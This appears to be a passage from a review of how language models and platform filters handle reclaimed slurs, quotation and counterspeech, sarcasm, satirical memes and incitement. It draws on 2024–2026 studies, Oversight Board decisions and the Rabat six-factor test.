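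### Would it help to know the author?

If the meaning of a slur depends on the speaker, a platform might give the model information about that person. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that explored this with tweets in Italian, Spanish and English containing terms for LGBTQ people. Nineteen teams submitted 61 sets of answers based on the tweets alone and 27 that could also use context such as the author's profile.

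Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went furthest in modelling the author. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from each tweet and profile whether the author seemed to belong to or side with the LGBTQ community, then trained a classifier that combined this guess with the text. It did no better than a simpler classifier. Its average F1 scores were 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler one, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simpler classifier also used the profiles, so the experiment shows only that adding an explicit guess about the author's identity didn't help, and leaves open whether the profiles themselves do.

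Results also varied widely between languages. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, applied one method to all three and reached an F1 for reclaimed uses of 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. They attribute this to the small number of reclaimed examples. Their method also deleted emojis, which can indicate tone. The labels can be debatable too. One English tweet is labelled as reclaimed although its author says they use an anti-trans slur only when working on their cars, and never for people.

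Platforms have good reasons not to take this approach very far. A platform that inferred users' sexual orientation to moderate their jokes would be collecting very sensitive information, and Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance. Even a correct guess would not always show whether someone was reclaiming a slur. One of their interviewees, a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it was for gay men to reclaim.

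### Using a word and mentioning it

Quotation and counterspeech are easier to handle than reclaimed use. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who writes that the charge "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes mentions the charge without making it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could make this distinction. They collected hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply that rebutted it. Human experts had written the replies to hate. The false statements were about COVID-19 vaccines, and the replies to them came partly from social media and partly from recruited writers. On average, a reply repeated three or four consecutive words from the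 statement it answered.

The models had two tasks. In one, they had to say whether a text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 took mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. In the other task, which is closer to moderation, the models had to say whether a text was hate speech or misinformation:

| System | Replies to hate flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed | Replies to misinformation flagged as misinformation |
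|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 4.5% of those in which it had made the distinction correctly. This is consistent with the confusion causing the false flags but doesn't prove it, since some replies may be harder on both tasks.

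Error rates also varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 1.2% of those that defended women. With replies to misinformation, the models made fewer mistakes when the reply rejected the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lying". They were more likely to mistake a calm correction that repeated words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine" for misinformation.

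GPT-4 flagged replies more often when they contained quotation marks, even though the marks show that the words are someone else's. Among replies to hate, it flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without, but the percentages and test statistics fit a sample of only seven replies with quotation marks, two of which were flagged. For replies to misinformation, the rates were 25.0% and 9.8%. This evidence is somewhat better, but it seems to rest on just 20 replies with quotation marks. People may also quote directly when the original language is especially harsh, so the quotation marks themselves may not be the cause.

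### Why teaching the distinction worked better

Gligorić and colleagues then told GPT-4 in the prompt that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave it examples of hateful texts and of texts that only mention hateful language, and asked it to reason step by step about which kind it was reading. The share of replies to hate that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. For misinformation, wrong flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2% and correct ones from 92.0% to 89.6%. The instruction alone, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, reduced wrong flags on replies to hate to 5.4%.

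This is a much better trade-off than ShieldGemma's, where the exemption also made the model judge derogatory posts more leniently. The model and the form of the instructions differed, but the more important reason is probably that the replies themselves showed the speaker's stance. A model that has learned to look for that stance can find it in a text that says a charge arises from medieval stereotypes. But a model can't use a definition of reclaimed use to work out who wrote "DOUBLED DOWN????".

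GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these error rates are of historical interest. The underlying difficulty probably persists, given how Zhang and colleagues' models handled quoted language. Chance and Chang also asked their models to sort posts into eight contexts, including quotation and counterspeech. GPT-4o chose the annotators' category 35% of the time, and 40% when given definitions. The definitions reduced WildLlama's score from 28% to 5% because they led it to put every post into one of three categories. People hardly agreed on these categories either, so a perfect score wasn't possible.

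The counterspeech in Gligorić and colleagues' hate speech test was also unusually civil. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied comments in 104 hateful Reddit communities. They identified counterspeech using a language model that was given both the reply and the comment it answered. Perspective rated the counterspeech less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than the other comments in those communities. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of counterspeech, as the table shows, so some of that difference may be error. Even so, real replies to hate are often insulting, and some would break a platform's rules against harassment regardless of what they were answering.

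People also find them hard to recognise. When three annotators sorted 336 of these exchanges into hate, counterspeech and other speech, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.52.

A model that has learned to excuse mentions of hateful claims might also miss real hate, because someone can spread such a claim by pretending to quote or question it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their hateful examples were statements that used the language openly. The small loss in recall therefore doesn't measure how the prompt would perform against people who know about the exception.

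### Twitch's filter as a contrast

A system that reacts mainly to words does far worse. The live-video platform Twitch offers streamers AutoMod, a tool that holds back chat messages. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning but doesn't describe it as a generative model. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) suspect that a list of forbidden words also removes some messages before they reach AutoMod. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments to streams that no other users could see.

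At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. The researchers took 110 hateful messages it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all of them.

They also tested Twitch's promise to allow sensitive words when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. GPT-4o wrote harmless educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These results suggest that the words around a sensitive phrase have little effect on whether AutoMod blocks a message. They don't estimate how often it blocks real users' harmless messages, because the test used so few phrases and a model wrote the sentences.

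AutoMod's decisions also did not seem to depend on the surrounding conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones appeared between them. This would be a serious problem when moderating counterspeech, because a reply may make sense only next to the message it answers.

When Shukla and colleagues gave language models Twitch's guidelines and the same kinds of messages, the models detected hate better than AutoMod. Switching to a language model could well be an improvement for a platform that relies on a filter like AutoMod. But the researchers didn't test those models on the empowering and educational sentences, so the audit doesn't show how many a language model would have blocked.

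## Sarcasm and satire: a Turkish test and what it shows

A writer who quotes someone usually shows whose words they are, but a sarcastic writer says one thing in their own voice, means another, and leaves the reader to notice. A satirist may voice a prejudice at length to make fun of the people who hold it.

To judge such a post, a model has to work out what the writer means, who the intended target is and whether that meaning attacks a protected group. Two posts from a Turkish discussion site show how a model can get this wrong. Under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", one user answered, "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world." Under a title about Syrians invading an Istanbul beach, another wrote that the Syrians were brothers who were tired from the war and should get to enjoy the beach a little.

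The answer about taxi drivers mocks a silly question, and the only people it might attack are drivers. The post about the beach sounds sympathetic but mocks refugees. A model that took both literally might permit both, which would be wrong for the beach post. A model that treated any mockery near a group's name as hostile would flag both, which would be wrong for the taxi answer.

### GPT-4.1 and Llama on 479 posts

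Both posts come from a test set that Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) describe in *SarcasTraps*. They collected 479 posts from Ekşi Sözlük, a site where users write short entries under shared titles. Three native speakers of Turkish labelled each post for hate speech and, separately, for sarcasm. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm. Agreement on reclaimed slurs was much lower, with alpha never above 0.21.

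GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B then received each post with its title and a short definition of hate speech. These were their errors:

| Kind of post | Posts | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful, literal | 124 | 32 flagged (26%) | 52 flagged (42%) |
| Not hateful, sarcastic | 107 | 59 flagged (55%) | 64 flagged (60%) |
| Hateful, literal | 154 | 2 missed (1%) | 3 missed (2%) |
| Hateful, sarcastic | 94 | 17 missed (18%) | 23 missed (24%) |

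The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Metin and Keküllüoğlu report. GPT-4.1's recall on the literal posts was 0.987, so it caught 152 of the 154 hateful ones. Its precision was 0.826, meaning that 82.6% of the posts it flagged were hateful, so it must have flagged 184 posts, 32 of them wrongly. On the sarcastic posts, its precision fell to 0.566, and the same calculation gives 136 flagged posts, of which 77 were hateful and 59 were not. Llama's precision fell from 0.744 to 0.526.

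A small part of the fall in precision comes from the mix of posts, because 55% of the literal posts were hateful but only 47% of the sarcastic ones were. If GPT-4.1 had kept the error rates it had on literal posts, its precision on the sarcastic ones would still have been about 0.77. The samples are so small that each false positive rate could be off by eight or nine points, but the gap between 26% on literal posts and 55% on sarcastic ones is far too large to be chance.

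Both models had little ability to tell hateful sarcastic posts from harmless ones. With sarcasm, GPT-4.1's agreement with the human labels (kappa) dropped from 0.75 to 0.26. Llama's F1 on the sarcastic posts was 0.620, slightly worse than the 0.637 from flagging every post.

The researchers also trained older kinds of classifier on two existing collections of Turkish hate speech. Unlike the language models, these classifiers erred mainly by missing sarcastic hate. They caught 66% to 82% of the literal hateful posts but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic ones, and all four versions missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful posts. They often missed mock praise and implied threats. They wrongly flagged only about 9% to 27% of the harmless sarcastic posts, far fewer than the language models did.

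One possible explanation is that the older classifiers had learned to recognise openly hateful wording, which sarcastic posts often lack. The language models may detect the contempt but misidentify its target. This would fit the researchers' observation that the language models often mistook sarcastic political comments and criticism for hate speech. Whatever the cause, a platform that replaced one of the older classifiers with GPT-4.1 would catch far more sarcastic hatred but also remove far more harmless sarcasm.

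### How far the Turkish result reaches

The test covers one language and three topics: Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees. Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected posts under titles where they expected hostility, so more than half of the posts are hateful. The error rates therefore can't be applied to an ordinary Turkish feed. Both language models predate 2026, and newer ones may do better.

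The posts also aren't matched pairs. A harmless literal post might be a friendly remark about Greek and Turkish soldiers, while a harmless sarcastic one might be a bitter joke about refugee policy. Some of the extra flags could come from the bitterness or the subject rather than the sarcasm. The models saw each post joined to its title, so a hostile title might also have caused some flags on harmless replies. To separate these causes, researchers could rewrite the sarcastic posts as plain statements of the same opinion and test both versions.

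The prompt may have made matters worse. It didn't mention sarcasm or make an exception for satire, and it asked for the verdict before the reason, as the Reddit prompt for GPT-3.5 did.

Some evidence suggests that newer models recognise sarcasm well. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched them on only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts.

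This test was easier than real moderation in two ways. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, which excluded posts ambiguous enough for strong models to label differently. And the models only had to identify sarcasm, not decide whether it attacked a protected group. A model could correctly label both the taxi driver post and the beach post as sarcastic and still remove the wrong one.

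Good results in English may not carry over to other languages either. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigeria, switching from standard English to Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm, and that tests built only from English texts don't capture this.

### Jokes and insults under YouTube videos

GPT-4.1 made far fewer false positives in *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), which tested three models on 5,080 comments, mostly in English, from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. The models had to identify bullying and harassment instead of hate speech.

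| Model | Harmless comments flagged (of 3,746) | Harmful comments missed (of 1,334) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 143 (3.8%) | 212 (15.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 354 (9.5%) | 167 (12.5%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83 (2.2%) | 373 (28.0%) |

Sarcasm and exaggeration led to errors in both directions. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the human reviewers took as ordinary, if exaggerated, criticism of a performance. All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic". Claude, however, missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which calls a video's creator insane by alluding to the asylum in the Batman comics. All three models missed some insults expressed through emojis or mock praise.

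Muminovic doesn't say how many of the errors involved sarcasm. Two people read 200 of the disagreements and grouped them by theme. The models output only 0 or 1, so the explanations for their mistakes are the readers' interpretations.

GPT-4.1's false positive rate on the YouTube comments was 3.8%, compared with 26% and 55% on the Turkish posts. The tasks and languages differ, but the model could find sarcasm just as hard in English and still have a low overall rate. Suppose 5% of the harmless YouTube comments were sarcastic, and the model wrongly flagged 55% of those but only 1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be 3.7%. A platform that looked only at this rate would miss that the model flagged more than half of the harmless sarcastic comments.

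### Memes, where the picture can change the meaning

The words in a meme may mean one thing alone and another with the picture. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) tests this by giving the same picture an openly hateful caption, an indirectly hateful one and a harmless one. GPT-4o classified all three versions of the paper's main example correctly, while three open models each got at least one wrong. This design can reveal a model that relies on the picture alone, because such a model would give all three versions the same verdict.

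Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, used a larger controlled set. They made 500 memes using 25 techniques, including mock praise, ironic approval and replies to hatred, and produced ten versions of each by changing only the group it named. They tested GPT-5-mini and several other models on 4,500 of the resulting memes and measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes.

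GPT-5-mini scored 0.74 on an older collection of hateful memes from Facebook and 0.50 on the new set, which is close to what guessing would score. Its accuracy on the new set was 58%, lower than the 67% it would have reached by flagging every meme.

When memes used irony, the models missed some hateful ones and wrongly flagged others. One hateful meme reads "we must not be anti" a group and then adds that it is opposite day. Qwen-3, an open model, missed 33 hateful memes of this kind, and GPT-5-mini missed 44 built on an insincere compliment. Models also flagged ironic praise and memes that mocked people for hating a group. Bhaskar and colleagues think the models gave more weight to the group's name appearing next to words such as "hate" than to the meme's meaning.

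Irony caused only some of the errors. The largest cluster of harmless memes that GPT-5-mini flagged had text in odd fonts or mixed capitals. The prompt also contributed, because it defined hateful memes without an exception for irony or for criticism of hatred. By contrast, *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to watch for sarcasm or parody and not to mark a meme as hateful if it criticises hateful views.

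Some of the labels in *FBHM* are debatable too. GPT-4.1-mini's largest listed cluster of false positives contains memes that tell groups with misspelt names, such as "Jewes", to go back. A moderator could reasonably remove these unless the picture changes the meaning. Most of the labels are probably sound, since two of the researchers labelled all 500 original memes separately and their agreement was high (kappa 0.84). The test is still limited because the memes come from templates and are all in English, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the best models now available.

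*ArPoMeme* (2026) tests models on Arabic political memes. People labelled 549 memes for hostility and found it in about a third. Llama 3.2 labelled every one hostile, so it had perfect recall but a precision of 0.343. AIN, a model built for Arabic, did better, with a recall of 0.678 and a precision of 0.453. Hostility towards a political opponent is not hate speech, so these aren't moderation errors as such. But a model that can't tell which political memes are hostile is unlikely to judge satire reliably.

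A model can also classify a meme correctly without understanding it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined the justifications models wrote for their verdicts on memes, lists correct classification with flawed reasoning as a type of error.

### Reading the "two buttons" meme

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's decisions, ruled on the *"Two buttons" meme* in 2021. The decision shows how people interpret satire and where they disagree. The case concerned human moderators, not an error by a language model.

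In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating character has to choose between two red buttons. The buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Read separately, one sentence denies a genocide and the other justifies it. The Board's majority found a different meaning by considering the whole post:

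| Part of the post | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Two buttons with conflicting statements | The cartoon exposes a contradiction and doesn't recommend either choice |
| A Turkish flag in place of the character's face | The statements belong to the Turkish government, not to the user |
| The character's sweat | The contradiction causes the character difficulty |
| A "thinking face" emoji before the meme | The user is probably being sarcastic |

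The majority also relied on outside knowledge of the Turkish government's position on the genocide. On this reading, the target is a government that both denies the killings and excuses them. Removing the meme to protect Armenians would therefore have been a mistake, since the user was taking their side.

A minority of the Board thought that the user might have been endorsing the statements, and that although satire can be ambiguous, its target should be clear. Facebook had similarly argued that the sweating character could be condemning the statements or embracing them. The majority's reading seems better, because someone who believed both statements would have little reason to present them as an embarrassing choice. But the disagreement matters for testing models, because if a test set contains this meme, its label records a majority vote, and a model that flags it has made the same judgment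 as some members of the Board.

The people who first moderated the meme also disagreed. One thought it broke the rule against hate speech, and another thought it broke a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook told the user about the cruelty rule, then upheld the removal under the hate speech rule without telling the user. It later said the cruelty rule did not apply, so human moderators can also give a user a wrong reason.

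Facebook had an unpublished exception for satire, which covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity that a user meant as criticism, especially on political, religious or social issues. On its page about the case, *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023), Meta nevertheless says that it does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". The Board told Facebook to publish the exception, and the company agreed, as Gizmodo reported in *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content*. A language model given only the public rules in 2020 would have had no satire exception to apply, although it might have used the one for posts that condemn hatred.

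### Threads, authors and the claim that it was a joke

The two buttons meme was a comment under another post, and many jokes make sense only as replies. But most systems still judge comments without the surrounding conversation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

Adding context doesn't always help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which article titles or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which general context made little difference or did harm. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tested a short description of the video on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments:

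| Model | Recall without and with context | False positive rate without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.647 → 0.791 | 15.1% → 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.582 → 0.692 | 3.9% → 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.603 → 0.785 | 9.0% → 13.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.517 → 0.626 | 3.8% → 7.5% |

The context was worthwhile for GPT-4.1, which caught 254 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19 more harmless ones. But it made every model flag more harmless comments, so it did not solve GPT-4.1's problem with harmless Turkish sarcasm. A video description may reveal whom a comment insults without showing that the writer is joking. The comment being answered might be better at revealing a joke, and it did help GPT-3.5 correct some of its wrong verdicts on Reddit. The Turkish test always included titles, so it can't show whether they helped.

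Information about the author could also help identify satire. In August 2023, a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands posted a cartoon of Taliban men lowering a car crusher onto a group of women, with a dial labelled "oppress-o-meter". Meta removed it under its rules on dangerous organisations and restored it after the Oversight Board raised the case, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The account does not attribute the mistake to a language model. A moderator who knew that the author was a professional political cartoonist would probably have suspected satire. Unlike sexual orientation, their profession is something cartoonists usually make public themselves. But most people who joke online are not professional satirists, and a model that gave known cartoonists more freedom could treat everyone else's satire more harshly.

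Users could instead label their own posts as satire. The Board's majority thought satire would be less effective if people had to declare their intent, while the minority wanted a clear statement when the satire wasn't obvious. A label that only moderators can see would avoid weakening the satire for readers.

Meta has introduced something like this for appeals. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* explains that, following the Oversight Board's recommendation, the company began letting people add context to their appeals on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. The Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten appellants added context, and one in three of those chose "it was a joke", which comes to nearly two million such claims in a month.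 The figures don't show how many of the claims were true.

People who post real hatred can also say that they were joking. Suppose a platform has removed 100 posts, of which 40 are harmless satire and 60 are real attacks. If 36 of the satirists and 30 of the attackers say that they were joking, 36 of the 66 claims are true, so the claim raises the chance that a post is satire from 40% to 55%. If the attackers then learn that the claim works and 54 of them make it, 36 of 90 claims are true. The chance is back to 40%, so the claim no longer helps the platform identify satire.

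Even an honest claim that a post is satire may not settle the case, because a joke can still attack a group or spread a falsehood. In *Deceptive Humor*, Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025) had GPT-4o write jokes based on false claims and grade how satirical they were from 1 to 3. When people graded 900 of the jokes, their agreement with the model's grades, measured by kappa, was only 0.36. A rule that permitted sufficiently satirical posts would therefore be hard to apply consistently.

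The Board recommended that human reviewers look first at appeals that claim an exception such as satire. A platform could follow this advice without telling the model about the user's claim. The claim would then affect how soon a person looks at the post, but an attacker could not change the model's verdict just by saying that the post was a joke.

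## Incitement: telling a call to violence from a slogan, a joke or a report

A user's claim to have been joking is harder to accept when the post seems to ask people to hurt someone. Suppose a user writes, "Forty Afghans are moving into the old school on Friday. Someone bring matches." This could be a call to burn the building down, or a nasty joke that nobody would act on. It could even be a sincere request for help, if the school has no electricity and a charity is collecting candles.

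Incitement is speech that urges others to discrimination, hostility or violence and is likely to produce it. How likely a post is to produce violence depends on its readers and on events around them, and a moderation model usually has no information about either.

### Six factors, and what one post can settle

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which came out of workshops on this subject held by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), contains a six-factor test. According to OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement should meet all six factors before it counts as a crime. The threshold is high because limits on free expression are supposed to be exceptional.

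| Factor | What it asks | What the post shows | What the model would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What was going on in society and politics at the time? | Afghans are about to arrive | Whether anyone has attacked similar shelters nearby |
| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with the audience? | Nothing | Whether the author is a local politician or a teenager with 12 followers |
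| Intent | Does the speaker mean to turn an audience against the group? Recklessness is not enough | A possible hint at arson | Replies and earlier posts that might reveal a joke or a candle collection |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct are the words? | A nationality, a place, a day and an indirect request | Very little |
| Extent | How far did it spread, and could the audience act on it? | Nothing | The number of readers and whether any live near the school |
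| Likelihood | Was there a reasonable probability of real action, and how soon? | A date | Whether any reader is inclined to act |

The text of a post is enough to judge only the fourth factor, content and form. A platform could supply some of the other information, because it knows how many people saw the post and what the author wrote before. Context and likelihood are harder to judge. *Hate speech severity assessment*, an adaptation of the Rabat test by the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, calls for an assessor with a deep understanding of the language, culture and politics involved.

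Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that extra context alone won't fix this kind of problem. They see harm as a property of the whole event of someone saying something to an audience, so a label on an isolated text measures the wrong thing. This seems right for extent and likelihood, which no label on the text alone could record. But they define toxicity by the stress an audience feels, which suits insults better than incitement. The dangerous readers are those who like the idea of burning down the school, and they may feel no stress.

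The Rabat test is also a test for courts, which can look back at what happened, while a moderator has to decide before Friday. A platform could reasonably remove the post about the matches without being sure that all six factors apply, as long as its rules allow that.

### What separates incitement from hate speech, threats and glorification

| Kind of speech | Example | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
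| Hate speech | "Afghans are vermin" | Attacks a group, without necessarily asking anyone to act |
| Threat | "I'll burn that school down" | Announces their own violence |
| Incitement | "Let's all go and burn it down on Friday" | Urges others to commit violence |
| Glorification | "Whoever burned the last one deserves a medal" | Praises violence that has already happened |
| Report | "A man at the meeting said we should burn it down" | Passes on someone else's words |

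The categories overlap, and glorification is probably the hardest to separate from incitement, because praise for one attack can encourage the next.

National laws differ in which incitement they punish. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues' *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) turned the European Union's minimum standard into yes-or-no questions. The standard makes it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. A German post that called left-wingers "sons of bitches" and added "Shoot 'em all!" counted as inciting violence but was not punishable under the minimum, because political views are not on the list. If the post about the matches said "refugees" instead of "Afghans", it would fall outside the minimum too. German law would still cover it, because Germany also protects "sections of the population".

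The EU standard is also broader than the word "incitement" suggests. Calling all Muslims rapists can be punishable as incitement to hatred even if the speaker doesn't call for violence. Zufall and colleagues took the meaning of "incite" from German case law, which requires more than endorsement. The United States has no law against hate speech as such.

Platforms set their own rules on incitement. Meta's rule on violence and incitement in early 2023 banned calls for serious violence whether or not the target belonged to a protected group. "Shoot 'em all!" would probably have broken that rule. So a model told only to find "incitement" could give an answer that is right under one platform's rules and wrong under another's.

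Even people using the same definitions find some kinds of incitement hard to identify. Two laypeople and a lawyer labelled posts for Zufall and colleagues. The laypeople agreed moderately well with each other on whether a post incited violence (a kappa of 0.56) and somewhat better with the lawyer (0.64 and 0.74). They agreed much less with each other on whether a post incited hatred (0.11), and one of them agreed with the lawyer no more than chance would predict. A platform should therefore expect more reliable labels if it asks about violence separately from hatred.

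The legal category is also small. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting, only 0.9%, or about four, were punishable under the EU minimum. A model trained to detect abuse has therefore been trained on very few examples of punishable speech.

### Ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights

Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, tested whether including human rights standards in the prompt would help a language model with hard cases. He used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated, but few later studies have given a moderation model legal standards so directly.

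His material came from ten judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which had found the speech protected in five and unprotected in five. The cases included genocide denial, leaflets against homosexuality, a Kurdish poet's work and a Russian blogger's angry comment about the police. Each prompt gave the model Facebook's hate speech policy and asked whether it would remove the text, whether it needed more context, which rules the text broke and how badly. Most of the prompts also added legal standards or exceptions:

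| Added to Facebook's policy | GPT-4 removed | GPT-3.5 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| A Council of Europe recommendation on hate speech | 79% | 72% |
| The Court's principles on hate speech | 90% | 83% |
| The Rabat factors | 64% | 95% |
| All three standards | 68% | 84% |
| All three, plus Facebook's exception for newsworthy posts | 47% | 45% |
| The same, plus the Court's principles on free expression | 55% | No answer |

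The Rabat factors are meant to set a high bar for restricting speech, yet GPT-3.5 removed twice as much when its prompt included them. With that prompt it removed nearly everything, which is why it caught all the unprotected texts but had a false positive rate of 91%. The figures fit 20 verdicts, in which it removed all nine texts that the Court had found unprotected and 10 of the 11 that the Court had protected.

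Vargas Penagos suggests that prompts focused on identifying hate speech make a model stricter, while prompts with exceptions make it more lenient. The table mostly supports this, although GPT-4 became slightly more lenient with the Rabat factors. Small differences in the table mean little because the models sometimes merged or skipped statements, which changed the number of verdicts from prompt to prompt.

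The most encouraging result concerns a report in which a journalist interviewed members of a racist youth group. In *Jersild v. Denmark*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his conviction over the interview violated his freedom of expression. GPT-4 removed the interview under every prompt, even when the text identified the speakers. Vargas Penagos then built two custom versions of ChatGPT and gave each one the Court's guide to free expression and its factsheet on hate speech. The version that was also given Facebook's rules removed the bare transcript but kept the interview when the text identified the speakers. Its stated reason was that the journalist was exposing extremists rather than promoting them.

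This is the right distinction, and the change in verdict suggests that the information about the speakers mattered. But in one explanation the model compared the text to the *Jersild* judgment by name, so it may have recognised a famous case. Vargas Penagos warns that the judgments could have been in the models' training data. A test with an unknown journalist would be more convincing.

The same custom model also misused *Perinçek v. Switzerland*, in which the Court protected a Turkish politician who had denied the Armenian genocide. The model decided to remove his statements and cited that judgment in its reasoning. The judgment exists and concerns these exact statements, so a reviewer who checked only whether the citation was real would have found nothing wrong.

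GPT-3.5 produced something closer to an invented rule. Asked which rule one of the same politician's statements had broken, it answered "Hate speech targeting ethnicity and historical events", but hate speech policies protect people, not events. Vargas Penagos doesn't call this rule invented, and it may just be a careless summary. GPT-3.5 also decided not to remove the statement, even though it rated the severity four out of five and the reason it gave supported removal.

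Counting the Court's judgments as the right answers is a serious problem because the prompts told the models to apply Facebook's policy. The Court decides whether a state may punish someone, and a platform can remove speech that no state may punish. Vargas Penagos makes this point himself and describes his test as qualitative. The false positive rates therefore measure how far the models departed from the Court's judgments, and some of the removals counted as false positives may have been correct under Facebook's rules.

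The test also provides less evidence about incitement than its legal standards suggest, because the policy in the prompts concerned hate speech. Vargas Penagos classified two of the ten cases as incitement, the Russian blogger's and an Azerbaijani journalist's, but he discusses two others in detail, *Perinçek* and *Jersild*.

### "Marg bar Khamenei"

In *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the Oversight Board found no incitement, although the slogan's literal words call for a man's death. The Board was correcting a human reviewer's mistake, not a language model's.

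In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, in which his beard forms a fist around a blindfolded woman in chains. The Farsi caption applied the phrase "marg bar" to the "anti-women Islamic government" and to Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters have long used it to mean "down with". Someone reported the post as hate speech, and a reviewer found that it broke the rule on violence and incitement. Meta removed the post and barred the user from creating any content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30. An automated system closed the user's appeal without anyone reading it.

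The reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance, which generally allowed "death to" statements unless the target fell into a confidential list of "high-risk" categories that included heads of state. Reviewers had to remove posts about those targets regardless of the rest of their content. Meta told the Board that it needed such "bright-line" rules to moderate at scale.

The Board applied the Rabat factors and reached the opposite result. The author was not a public figure and did not seem to want violence. The protests made such rhetoric predictable. Readers would not have taken the slogan as a call to attack Khamenei, and violence was unlikely.

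The Board also declined to call the words harmless in every context. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be far more dangerous, because the novelist lives under a religious edict calling for his death and had recently survived an attempt on his life. Posts saying "death to" a politician during an event like the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol would also need to be removed quickly, because politicians were clearly at risk and English speakers are less likely to hear the phrase as a slogan. The Board considered "I will kill" more directly threatening than "death to", but Meta had temporarily allowed Iranians to post "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother".

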